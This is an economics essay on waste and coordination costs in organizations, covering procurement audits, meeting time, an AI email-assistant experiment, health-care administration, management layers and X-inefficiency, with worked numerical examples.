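Governments try to prevent active waste by making officials document and justify what they buy. In Punjab, Pakistan, the Accountant General's office also had to approve each payment to a supplier. In an experiment that began in 2014, Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested the effect of relaxing this check (World Bank, *What we've been reading about rules and discretion in public procurement*).

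Researchers randomly divided 600 procurement officers into four groups. Officers in the first group could approve payments themselves. Those in the second competed for prizes of half to two months' salary for getting the best value for money. The third group got both changes, and the fourth got neither.

Autonomy lowered prices by 9 percent without lowering quality. The prizes had no effect on value for money. Autonomy saved more in districts where the Accountant General's office had approved many purchases only in June, the last month of the financial year. This pattern suggests that the office had been delaying approvals. Suppliers presumably charge more when they expect to be paid late.

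The people who enforce the rules on the taxpayer's behalf are agents too, and *Procurement in Focus* points out that they have a moral hazard problem of their own. Their superiors may blame them for approving a crooked invoice but are less likely to notice when they delay an honest one.

Audits can also push officials toward worse ways of buying. In Chile, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable contracts that officials awarded directly, and found twice as many violations in the auctions. Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz found that after an audit, officials held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly, so fewer suppliers competed.

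Awarding contracts directly, without competitive bidding, can be expensive. A study of Italian refuse collection examined the effect of the competition authority stopping towns from doing this without good reason. According to MLex's *Italian waste-management interventions potentially saved €120m, study finds* (2026), the authority's interventions between 2023 and 2025 could have cut collection and transport costs by 20 percent, though this saving was not measured.

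### Missing materials in Indonesian roads

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) is the best-known evidence that governments have good reason to worry about theft, though the Italian and Pakistani results might suggest that they worry too much. Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money.

Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel each road contained. He combined these quantities with local prices and wages to estimate what each road should have cost, then compared this with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so the engineers also built short test roads to measure the normal loss.

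Before work began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely check their project. In villages with the usual audit chance of about 4 percent, about 28 percent of the spending was missing. The guarantee of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

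Theft was large in Indonesia and audits reduced it, but around a fifth of the money still disappeared even when officials knew that the auditors were coming. The contrast with Pakistan is smaller than it looks, because the Indonesian projects had almost no audits before Olken's study, while the Punjabi officers already needed approval for every payment.

The 28 percent cannot be compared directly with the 4 percent for active waste in Italy. Olken measured money that never reached the road, but his method would not detect a road that was badly planned or in the wrong place. Roads also offer more opportunities for theft than office supplies, because nobody can look up the right price of a road or easily see how much gravel is under the surface. Richer countries have a related problem with contracts that are hard to compare. In the Czech Republic, according to *Procurement in Focus*, firms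 connected to politicians charged 11 percent too much, with no gain in quality.

### Passive waste and divided goals

Passive waste, like active waste, can include agency costs. Ferraresi describes passive waste as arising when officials lack the skill to keep costs down, have no incentive to do so, or face regulations that make buying cumbersome. These causes relate to divided goals in different ways.

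An official who can't judge what a laptop should cost would overpay even if he cared only about the taxpayer, so he needs training or a published price. An official who could find a cheaper laptop but doesn't bother is shirking, like a teacher who stays at home on full pay. Bandiera and colleagues classify his overspending as passive waste because he has no bribe to protect, but it is an agency cost.

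Losses caused by rules are harder to classify. Suppose an honest official finds a good price, but the offer expires while she collects the three signatures she needs. She wants what the taxpayer wants, and so may everyone who has to sign. But the government requires the signatures because some other official might steal, so the money lost through the delay is part of the cost of monitoring. If all officials could be trusted, the rule would be unnecessary, though they would still need some paperwork to tell the finance ministry what they had ordered.

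By the Italian estimates, divided goals would waste about 4 percent of spending on these goods if all the passive waste came from lack of skill, and the full 21 percent if it all came from indifference and rules against corruption. The Pakistani experiment suggests that rules can matter a good deal. The failure of its prizes is weak evidence against indifference as a cause of waste, since an officer who saw no chance of winning had no reason to try harder.

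## Time spent on meetings, messages and administration

Even officials who cared only about the taxpayer would have to ask staff what they need and check the budget before buying laptops. People in offices spend a large part of the week on such exchanges. The rest of their work depends on much of this time, so not all of it should be counted as a coordination cost.

### Why specialists have to talk to each other

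A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a doctor who operates now and then, but other doctors have to send her the right patients. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper first published in 1992, asked how finely a group should divide its work. In their model each of *n* members does 1/*n* of the tasks, and net output per member is

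*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*).

*B* is what each member would produce without coordination costs. It rises with the number of members, *n*, because people in a larger group can each do fewer tasks and get better at them. It also rises with *H*, the members' general knowledge. *C* is the coordination cost per member, and it rises with *n* too. The group is at its best size when one more member would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

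Suppose that *B* is $100 × √*n* a day, and that each member uses up $10 worth of time a day on each colleague.

| Members | Output per member before coordination | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $200 | $30 | $170 |
| 25 | $500 | $240 | $260 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $990 | $10 |

With these numbers, the best size is 25 members. Coordination takes up 48 percent of their potential output, but each member still nets 2.6 times as much as someone working alone.

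If a new tool halves the cost of dealing with a colleague, to $5 a day, net output in a group of 25 rises to $380 each. That is 1.46 times its old level, as the loss multiplier predicts for a halved loss. But the best group size also rises, to 100, and at that size each member nets $505, or 1.94 times the old level. Coordination then takes up 49.5 percent of potential output, slightly more than before. Cheaper communication can therefore make people much more productive without reducing the share of time they spend communicating. The multiplier leaves out the gain from enlarging the group, though that gain would be smaller if specialization raised output less than it does in this example.

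Becker and Murphy point out that most pediatricians do not specialize in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several doctors if pediatricians specialized this way. Liver disease and cancer are exceptions, because treating them takes so much knowledge. As medical knowledge grew, specializing became more worthwhile. At most 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 percent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote.

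Their *C* also includes agency costs, such as shirking and holding out for a bigger share. They suggest that traditional families could divide their work extensively partly because relatives cared about each other and were less inclined to shirk or hold out.

The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows faster than the group. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. If every pair needed ten minutes a week, each person would spend 1.5 hours a week talking to colleagues in the group of ten and 16.5 hours in the group of a hundred.

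Large organizations arrange work so that most pairs of employees never need to talk. They put people who work together in the same unit, write standard procedures and pass information through managers, although some of it gets lost. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, studied HCL Technologies, an Indian company with more than 150,000 employees. Over four weeks, the average employee in their data had meaningful contact with about 19 colleagues.

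### Diaries, memory and computer logs

The easiest way to find out how people spend their time is to ask them. The consulting firm McKinsey does this with chief executives, but Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) point out in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* that the executives have to answer from long-term memory. McKinsey also sells management advice, so it stands to gain if executives conclude that they use their time badly.

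Bandiera and colleagues relied much less on memory. They followed 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries for a week each, phoning the executive or an assistant each morning to ask about the day's plans and each evening to ask what had happened. The executives spent 70 percent of their time with other people, in person or by phone, video or e-mail. They spent most of the rest on supporting activities such as traveling to and preparing for meetings.

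In Porter and Nohria's *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), assistants to 27 chief executives of large companies logged their bosses' time in 15-minute intervals for 13 weeks. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72 percent of that time in meetings, according to BloombergQuint. They had all attended a Harvard workshop led by Porter and Nohria, so they may not be typical.

Chief executives spend most of their working time in meetings. Bandiera and colleagues used an algorithm to place chief executives' diaries on a scale from "manager" to "leader". Leaders spent more time with other top executives and in meetings that brought several departments together, while managers had more one-to-one meetings and spent more time with production staff. Firms whose chief executive was one standard deviation closer to the leader end had 7 percent higher sales from the same labor and capital. Productivity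 rose gradually after a firm hired a leader. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of firms have the wrong type of chief executive for their needs, but they do not conclude that every firm needs a leader.

Computer logs avoid errors of memory, but their results depend on what the software counts as work. HCL had two systems. One counted only time spent actively using work software or in scheduled meetings, and recorded about 5 hours a day, or 25 hours over a five-day week. The other, which the researchers used for 914 employees, also counted short breaks between e-mails and recorded about 45 hours a week. Those employees spent 10 hours a week in meetings and calls, which is 23 percent of a 45-hour week but about 40 percent of the 25 hours that the stricter system would have recorded.

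### IT staff who moved home

HCL switched its staff to working from home in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Gibbs and colleagues compared each employee's work before and after the switch. The company measured output against monthly targets, such as finishing a set number of pieces of code, and counted only work that met its quality standards. It did not change the targets when people began working from home.

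Employees worked 1.6 to 2.1 hours a day longer and produced the same amount or slightly less. Output per hour fell by 19 percent according to the stricter system and by about 8 percent according to the looser one. Time in meetings and calls rose by 0.7 to 1.25 hours a week, and employees sent 17 percent more e-mails. They lost 1.4 to 2.7 hours a week of *focus time*, defined as blocks of at least two hours without meetings, calls or e-mails.

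Gibbs and colleagues attribute much of the lost productivity to communication becoming harder. Weekly hours rose by 6 for employees who had been in touch with many colleagues before the move to working from home, but by only 3.5 for the others, which supports this explanation. Everyone began working from home at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the decline could be due to the pandemic. But productivity did not follow infection rates or the easing of lockdowns. Employees with children at home lost more productivity, but those without also became less productive.

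The extra meeting time was only about a quarter of the additional hours that the looser system recorded. Coordination can also disrupt work in ways that total meeting hours don't measure. If a programmer has three free hours and gets a half-hour call in the middle, a diary will show half an hour of communication, but she no longer has two uninterrupted hours. And a question she used to settle by turning to the next desk may now hold her up until someone answers a message.

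### An AI assistant for e-mail and meetings

If an organization could handle the same messages in less time, some of the original time was avoidable. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that can summarize e-mails and meetings, draft replies and flag messages that need an answer. The experiment ran at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024 and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers.

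Before the experiment, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on e-mail and 5.2 hours in video meetings. The e-mail figure may be too high. If someone opened one message at 10:00 and another at 10:14, the software counted all 14 minutes as e-mail time, even if she spent most of them on something else.

Workers who received the assistant spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail than those who didn't. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent. They attribute the whole difference to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. Workers with the assistant replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to reply.

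Meeting time did not change significantly, although workers used the assistant more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that workers may have used the time they saved to do more in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), gives the example of holding more brainstorming sessions. The second explanation is that a worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but she can't shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree.

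They favor the second explanation because time spent in recurring meetings did not change either, while workers with the assistant became slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves. If this explanation is right, meeting time should fall once whole teams have the assistant. Workers with more colleagues who had it did not cut their meetings, but this was a weak test because even in that group, only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average.

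The 1.3 hours saved on e-mail are about 3 percent of a 40-hour week, so they would raise output by about 3 percent only if people put them to equally good use. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without e-mail, but they did not complete significantly more documents. The experiment had no clear measure of productivity, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the assistant. The assistant has become more capable since the experiment ended, so the size of the saving is dated, but a better assistant would not by itself make colleagues agree to meet less.

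### Paperwork between hospitals and insurers

Administration costs more than e-mail in some industries, and much of it consists of dealing with other organizations. *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017* (Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler, 2020) estimated what each country spends on administering health care, as distinct from providing it. The estimates used the accounts of more than 5,000 American hospitals, similar data from Canada, and a 2011 survey of the time doctors' offices spent dealing with insurers.

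Health care administration cost $812 billion in the United States, or 23 percent of all health spending. Excluding dentists, pharmacies and some other services, for which the study had no data on administration, the share was 34 percent, compared with 17 percent in Canada.

In Canada, doctors bill a single public insurer in each province, and most hospitals receive a lump sum for the year. American doctors and hospitals bill many insurers with different prices and rules. American doctors and their staff spent 80 hours a week per doctor dealing with insurers, compared with 21 hours in Canada. Doctors themselves accounted for 3.4 of the 80 hours, and nurses and clerks for most of the rest.

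If administration took up 17 percent of American spending instead of 34 percent, the same money would buy about

83 / 66 ≈ 1.26

times as much care. That probably overstates the possible gain. Insurers' profits count as administration in these figures, although they are a transfer. Some of the insurers' checks also catch bills for treatment that nobody needed or received. And a hospital with a lump sum has less reason to treat an additional patient. Himmelstein and Woolhandler are not neutral either, since they co-founded Physicians for a National Health Program, which campaigns for a system like Canada's. The gap between the countries is large enough to survive a good deal of error, but it is less certain how much of it is waste.

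Computers have not reduced administration's share of American health spending. In 1962 IBM announced that an early electronic record system would free doctors from paperwork. The same researchers estimate that administration's share rose from 22 percent in 1983 to 31 percent in 1999 and 34 percent in 2017, while nearly all billing moved to computers. One possible reason is that cheaper billing made more complicated bills worthwhile, much as easier communication led to a larger group in the earlier example.

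Insurers' overhead and doctors' dealings with insurers make up $426 billion of the $812 billion. Another $304 billion is hospital administration, which includes both billing and the hospitals' own management. A hospital whose staff shared every goal could save on supervision but would still have to fill in the insurers' forms, because insurers do not trust it to send honest bills. The hospital and the insurer would also have to share a goal to avoid most of that cost.

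Companies can also move communication into or out of the firm. Becker and Murphy note that a firm's rules coordinate specialists who work for it, while contracts coordinate those who work for different firms. If a carmaker starts buying doors instead of making them, its engineers may have fewer meetings, but its buyers and lawyers have more to negotiate. Counting only internal meetings would make the company look better coordinated even if its total coordination costs had not changed.

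### How much communication could go

Communicating takes time, but that time is a loss only if the organization could have done without the communication. The trucking dispatcher's first call to a depot was worth more than the time it took, and a second would have been wasted, but a time log would record them as two calls of equal length.

Researchers would have to change the amount of communication and measure output to tell how much of it is wasted. Suppose each engineer on a team spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week in meetings. If the company cancels half the meetings, each engineer has 35 hours for other work instead of 30, or 17 percent more. Output should rise by about 17 percent if the canceled meetings were useless. If it rises by only 5 percent, the meetings were worth something but less than the time they took, and if it falls, they were worth more than that time.

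A convincing experiment would choose whole teams at random, because one person can't cancel a meeting for everyone else. It would have to measure quality and run long enough to catch mistakes that appear months later, such as two engineers building parts that don't fit together. Researchers would also have to check whether people replaced the meetings with messages. In the HCL study, Gibbs and colleagues had a good measure of output, but many other things changed when people began working from home. Dillon and colleagues assigned the AI assistant at random but could not measure output well.

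Even this experiment would not show how much communication comes from people wanting different things, unless researchers also knew what people were trying to achieve when they met. Associations Now (2018) quotes Porter and Nohria as writing that chief executives meet people to "create alignment, win support, and gather the information needed to make good decisions". If everyone already wanted the same result, executives would have less need to win support and division heads would have no reason to lobby them, but executives would still have to gather the information. Some meetings may mainly serve the executive. In *What Do CEOs Do?*, Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues (2012) found patterns suggesting that time with people outside the firm helps chief executives more and the firm less, and that executives spend more time this way when owners have weaker control over them.

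## Management layers and the size of organizations

Chief executives spend most of their week with other people, but they have time for only a limited number. The number of people who report directly to one manager is called the *span of control*. When an organization outgrows one manager's span, it needs several managers and then someone to manage them. If every layer loses some information or effort, the largest organizations should lose the most.

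### How layers grow with size

Suppose an organization has 100,000 production workers and every manager has 10 subordinates. The workers need 10,000 managers, who need 1,000 managers of their own, and so on up to a single chief executive. That makes five layers of management and

10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 11,111 managers.

If each manager supervises *s* people, *N* production workers need about log *N* / log *s* layers of managers and (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1) managers in total. If *s* is 10, the workforce has to grow tenfold to need one more layer.

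The number of managers per worker hardly changes with a firm's size. A firm with 1,000 workers needs 111 managers, which is also about 11 for every 100 workers. Higher managers earn more, but there are too few to add much to the total cost. If pay rises by half at each layer, managers cost 17.6 percent of the production workers' wages in both firms. Managers' salaries therefore can't explain why a large organization would be less efficient than a small one.

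The span matters much more. If each manager can handle only five people, the 100,000 workers need eight layers and about 25,000 managers.

### Losing a tenth at every layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, offered a reason why layers might cost more than their salaries. In his model, each layer of management passes on only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intended. After *k* layers, the share that remains is *a*^*k*. If *a* is 0.9, five layers leave

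0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent

of what the chief executive intended. If *a* is 0.95, they leave 77 percent. If output falls in the same proportion, the loss multipliers are 1.69 and 1.29.

These losses are large, but Williamson assumed the value of *a* rather than measuring it, and small changes in *a* have large effects. Suppose a worker would produce $100 a day if nothing were lost between him and the chief executive, and costs the firm $60 a day, including his share of the managers' pay. With a span of 10 and *a* = 0.9, the firm has the following choices.

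| Layers of management | Production workers | Output per worker | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $72.90 | $12,900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $65.61 | $56,100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | $59.05 | −$95,100 |

The firm does best with four layers and 10,000 workers. If *a* were 0.95 instead, it would do best with nine layers and a billion workers. The model can explain why firms stop growing, but it can't predict at what size they will stop unless someone measures *a*.

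The layers also probably do not all lose the same fraction. A chief executive can write to all the staff or visit a factory herself, and internal auditors can report straight to the top.

### Shirking supervisors and problem solvers

Williamson's chain can lose information even if everyone in it wants the same thing. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modeled a loss from shirking instead. In their model, it matters whether employees know when someone is watching them.

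Suppose employees know when they are being watched and work only then. If the owner watches her managers for 90 percent of the day, they work for 90 percent of it. If the managers watch their staff for 90 percent of that time, the staff work for 81 percent of the day. If the staff do the same with the people below them, those people work for 73 percent. The losses build up as in Williamson's model and limit the size of the firm.

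If checks come without warning, an employee who wants to keep his job has to work all day, and so does his supervisor. Each new layer still costs money, but slacking no longer builds up from one layer to the next. Calvo and Wellisz showed that the number of layers then doesn't limit the firm's size. Surprise inspections are therefore worth more in a tall organization than in a flat one.

In both models, managers only pass on orders or watch people. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), managers are specialists who solve rare problems. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones up, so only a few people have to learn how to solve those.

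Suppose 50 workers each face one problem a day, and each problem they solve yields one unit of output. If they can solve 80 percent of the problems, they produce 40 units. A manager who can solve the rest needs a tenth of a day for each one, so she has just enough time for all 10. Including her, 51 people now produce 50 units, and output per person rises from 0.8 to 0.98. If the workers could solve only 60 percent of the problems, she could support only 25 of them.

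Nobody in this example shirks, so the manager would be just as useful to people who shared every goal. Their coordination cost is the time she spends understanding each problem. If understanding each one took her only a twentieth of a day, she could support 100 workers instead of 50.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on American lawyers' earnings and how the lawyers organized their work to estimate that this kind of hierarchy raised production by at least 30 percent. A 30 percent gain means that output would be about 23 percent lower without the hierarchy (1 − 1/1.3). The estimate relies on a model much like Garicano's, so it would be too high if law offices have layers for other reasons, such as monitoring junior lawyers.

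### What happens when firms add a layer

*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) looked for the same pattern in French manufacturing between 2002 and 2007. It sorted each firm's employees into up to four layers: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and salaried owners and directors. These layers are job categories, not steps in a chain of command, so a giant carmaker has no more of them than a factory with 100 employees.

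About 13 percent of firms added a management layer in a given year. These firms contributed 40 percent of the total change in *value added*, meaning sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. Average pay in their existing layers fell by about 12 percent relative to the trend, mainly because they hired less experienced people rather than cutting anyone's wages. Firms that grew without adding a layer paid more at every level.

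Garicano's model can explain this, because workers need to know less once a new manager solves the hardest problems. The model also predicts that existing managers will then have fewer subordinates each, since less knowledgeable workers need more help. In the French data, existing managers mostly had more subordinates each. Caliendo and colleagues did not try to establish whether the new layers caused any of these changes.

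*Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring the effect on output. It found that when a change in demand or productivity led a firm to add a management layer, the firm produced about 6 percent more from the same inputs, but its productivity measured in revenue fell by about 3 percent.

Both results can hold because the firm also cut its prices. Say a firm makes 100 pullovers and sells them for €10 each. After adding a layer of management, it makes 106 with the same inputs, but it lowers the price to €9.15 to sell the larger output. Its revenue from those inputs falls from €1,000 to about €970. An economist who had only the sales figures would conclude that the new layer had made the firm less productive.

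Firms that expect to do well may add layers, which would make the layers look more useful than they are. To account for this, Caliendo and colleagues also studied Portuguese clothing and textile firms that lost business when import quotas ended after China joined the World Trade Organization. One pullover maker dropped layers and sold half as many garments at a 35 percent higher price. It produced 53 percent less from the same inputs, but its productivity measured in revenue rose by 10 percent. Across the sector, the effects of changing layers were consistent with the main results.

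The 6 percent gain can't be used to calculate Williamson's *a*, because it already reflects any control the firm lost by adding the layer. It also comes from firms that had a reason to reorganize. Adding a sixth layer might have a very different effect.

### Flatter companies

Large American companies have also removed layers. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) studied about 300 of them from 1986 onward and found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. Division heads who moved closer to the top received higher pay and stronger long-term incentives.

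Guadalupe and Wulf (2008), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, found that companies became flatter when they faced more competition. Some of the old layers may have been wasteful, and companies could no longer afford them. Or the layers may have been useful when there was little competition, but became a hindrance once companies had to react faster to rivals. The study did not measure how much output companies gained by removing layers.

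The evidence also covers only the top of the hierarchy. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, disputes that firms in general have become smaller and flatter. He argues that information technology lowers the cost of managing people inside a firm as well as the cost of dealing with outsiders, so it could make firms larger or smaller, and taller or flatter. In France, the average number of layers fell only from 2.60 in 2002 to 2.51 in 2007.

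### Engineers in small firms

Small firms may also find it easier to reward good work. *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D* (Zenger, 1994) compared how large and small firms employ engineers. (A *diseconomy of scale* is a disadvantage of being large.) Small firms were better at tying pay to performance, and they attracted and kept engineers of higher ability.

Some of this loss is only talent moving between firms, as when fast windshield installers moved to Safelite. The economy loses output only if engineers work less hard or are less useful at large firms. Zenger's findings apply best to research and development, where it is hard to judge an employee's contribution from a distance. A steelworker's output is easier to measure, so a large steel company may not have this disadvantage.

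### The $3 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of excess management, $3 trillion a year in the United States, is much larger than any of these effects. It comes from Hamel and Zanini (2016), *The $3 Trillion Prize for Busting Bureaucracy (and how to claim it)*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there too many bosses, and is that ruining our economy?* describes the two as "anti-bureaucracy activists".

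Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini estimated that the United States had 23.8 million managers, supervisors and administrators in 2014, or one for every 4.7 other employees. They assumed that organizations could run with one for every 10, as some companies they admire do, and that this would free 12.5 million people for other work.

They then added the time that other employees waste on internal rules. In a Deloitte survey, 137 Australian businesses estimated that such rules took up 16 percent of these employees' time. Hamel and Zanini assumed that half of that time was wasted, the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time workers. Together with the surplus managers, that makes 21.4 million people. If each of them produced $141,000 a year in a more useful job, the country would gain

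21.4 million × $141,000 ≈ $3 trillion,

or 17 percent of GDP. That is a gain over actual output, so the loss multiplier is 1.17.

The businesses in the Deloitte survey considered only 12 to 24 percent of their internal rules unnecessary or of little value, depending on the department. Using the midpoint of 18 percent as the share of time wasted, instead of Hamel and Zanini's 50 percent, would lower the total to about $2.1 trillion. Hamel and Zanini defend the higher figure by citing polls in which managers complain about budgets and performance reviews, but managers can find a process annoying even when it is useful.

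The number of managers is also uncertain. Managers and administrators made up 14 percent of the workforce in one government survey and 21 percent in another. Hamel and Zanini averaged the two for each occupation. Reaching the same target of one manager for every 10 workers would free about 7 million people under the lower figure and about 18 million under the higher one.

The weakest part of the estimate is the choice of companies to copy. Hamel and Zanini chose lightly managed companies that are successful, which leaves out any that failed. Their examples include the steelmaker Nucor, the Swedish bank Svenska Handelsbanken and a General Electric engine plant in Durham, North Carolina. The engine plant has more than 300 technicians and one supervisor, and is more than twice as productive as comparable General Electric plants. Handelsbanken has three levels for 12,000 people, so its managers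 must average more than 20 direct reports even if all three levels are managers.

Other differences could explain why these companies do well. Nucor's revenue per employee was nearly twice US Steel's, but Nucor makes its steel mostly from scrap. US Steel relied heavily on iron ore, and making steel from ore takes more steps and more workers.

These companies still need management work, and Hamel and Zanini explain that self-managing teams do much of it. Ten technicians who each spend four hours a week on scheduling and hiring use as much time as one full-time manager. Their decisions may be better because they know the work, but the company spends more time on management than its organization chart shows.

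An existing company may also struggle to copy them, since most of them worked this way from the start. Hamel and Zanini themselves mention Zappos, an online shoe retailer that tried to replace its managers with a system of self-governing groups. Staff turnover rose to 30 percent in 2015, and many of those who stayed were confused and demoralized.

Hamel (2016), in *Bureaucracy's $3 Trillion Price Tag*, describes the 21.4 million people as "creating little or no economic value". That may be true of some managers, but others solve problems that their subordinates can't, as in Garicano's model. The estimate also combines managers who watch for shirking with administrators who keep track of orders, so it wouldn't isolate agency costs even if the total were right. The total is best read as a guess at what American organizations could gain if nearly all of them could be run like a few exceptional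 ones.

### Why large firms can still be more productive

Large firms are often more productive than small ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if management layers lowered productivity. In the averages that Caliendo and colleagues report for France, firms with one layer produced about €26 of value added per hour of work, and firms with four produced about €42. Larger firms may have better machines and more skilled workers, but there is no sign in these figures that layers do them serious harm.

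The objection doesn't account for firms choosing their size. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, quotes the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction itself would cost more than leaving it to the market. A firm with an excellent product can lose more through its management layers before it reaches that point.

Two hypothetical firms both lose a tenth at every layer and pay each worker $60 a day. Workers at the first, the firm in the earlier table, could each produce $100 a day. The second has a worse product, so its workers could each produce only $80.

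| | Better product | Worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable number of layers | 4 | 2 |
| Production workers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of potential output lost | 34% | 19% |
| Output per worker | $65.61 | $64.80 |

The larger firm is slightly more productive even though it loses a much larger share of its potential. The last row alone therefore doesn't show the loss from its two extra layers.

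Part of the loss also falls outside the firm. If the larger firm could add a fifth layer without further losses, it would hire another 90,000 people, who would produce more there than at the firm with the worse product. The larger firm's accounts don't include this forgone output, so its loss multiplier of 1.52 (1/0.656) leaves out the gain from expanding, as in the earlier example of a group that could grow once communication became easier.

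Companies with more than 100,000 employees survive in competition with much smaller rivals, so their losses from management layers can't be larger than the advantages they get from better products, cheaper supplies or more specialized staff. A government department usually has no rivals, and legislators decide how much work it has to do, so it can keep growing after the losses from another layer exceed the benefits.

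## X-inefficiency and the distance from best practice

A private firm with weak rivals can also survive while wasting a good deal. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) argued that economies lose far more from such waste than from monopolies and tariffs that steer resources into the wrong industries. This waste, called *X-inefficiency*, is the gap between what an organization produces and what it could produce with the same inputs. Leibenstein chose the vague letter X because he thought weak motivation caused much of the gap but not all of it.

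Economists usually assume that firms keep their costs as low as they can, so the article drew what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a "firestorm of criticism". Economists have since measured large gaps between similar firms in many industries, but it is harder to establish how much of each gap is waste.

### Losses between markets and inside firms

When Leibenstein wrote, economists had estimated what countries lose through *misallocation*, where some industries get too few resources and others too many. He collected seven estimates of the damage from monopolies or tariffs. Six were below 0.2 percent of national product, and the largest was at most 1 percent. He set aside a figure of 9 to 15 percent for Chile because it came from personal impressions rather than data.

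A calculation of his explains why the numbers are so small. Suppose that monopolies make half of everything a country produces, charge 20 percent too much and sell 30 percent less as a result. The lost sales would have been worth up to 20 percent more to buyers than the goods cost to make, or about 10 percent on average. The country therefore loses

½ × 20% × 30% × ½ = 1.5% of its output.

The extra 20 percent that the remaining customers pay is a transfer to the monopolist. But if weak competition also lets these industries' costs run 5 percent too high, the waste applies to every unit they make and comes to about 2.5 percent of the country's output.

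Leibenstein relied on case studies for evidence that costs do run too high. In the 1950s the International Labour Organization sent experts to factories in several countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel. The experts rearranged machines, reduced waste and changed how workers were paid, apparently without any new capital. Savings often exceeded 25 percent. An Israeli refrigerator assembler, for example, needed 43 percent less labor and capital for each refrigerator. Leibenstein also described two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years one had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers began to improve the weaker one with the same workforce.

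Leibenstein admitted that these firms might not be typical. Some of the savings applied only to a single operation, such as polishing saucepans, and they left out materials. If materials made up half of the refrigerator assembler's costs, its total costs would have fallen by about 21 percent, not 43. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic*, he put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the loss from misallocation, but his 1966 evidence compared savings at individual firms with misallocation losses across whole economies. His misallocation figures also left out losses from resources going to the wrong firms within an industry, which economists have since studied closely.

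### Stigler's objection

George Stigler replied in 1976 that Leibenstein had mistaken other things, including comfort, for waste. Installers who fit fewer windshields have an easier day, and in Stigler's view they have produced that ease in place of some of the goods. Leibenstein would count all the missing windshields as waste. But he too wrote that people trade effort for less pressure and better relations with their colleagues, so the two men differed less about the facts than about what to count. Leibenstein's count is the relevant one for estimating how much more people could produce.

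Stigler's other point was that firms differ in what they know and in the inputs they have. In *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Leibenstein took him to be saying that X-efficiency was an illusion and that the real issue was ignorance. A factory with older machines or less skilled workers has poorer inputs than its rival, even if both report the same number of machines and workers. It could catch up only by paying for better inputs, which might cost more than it gained.

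Leibenstein gave a partial answer in his 1966 article. Some managers learned a better method from the visiting experts, used it in one part of the factory and never extended it to the rest. Others went back to their old methods after the experts left. They must have known the better method by then, although they may have found it more trouble than it looked to an outsider.

### Estimating the frontier

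To measure X-inefficiency across an industry, economists need to know what each firm could have produced. They usually infer this from the best performers in their data, which define the *frontier*. *Efficiency of Financial Institutions* (Berger and Humphrey, 1997) reviews the main methods.

*Data envelopment analysis* draws a boundary around the best performers and measures how far the others are from it. Suppose three bank branches each process 100 loans a week.

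| Branch | Staff hours | Computer hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 |

A uses the least staff time and B the least computer time, so both are on the frontier. C is not on the frontier because it uses 50 hours each of staff and computer time, while processing half the loans A's way and half B's way would take 40 hours of each. C's efficiency score is therefore 40/50, or 0.8, meaning it could do the same work with 80 percent of its inputs.

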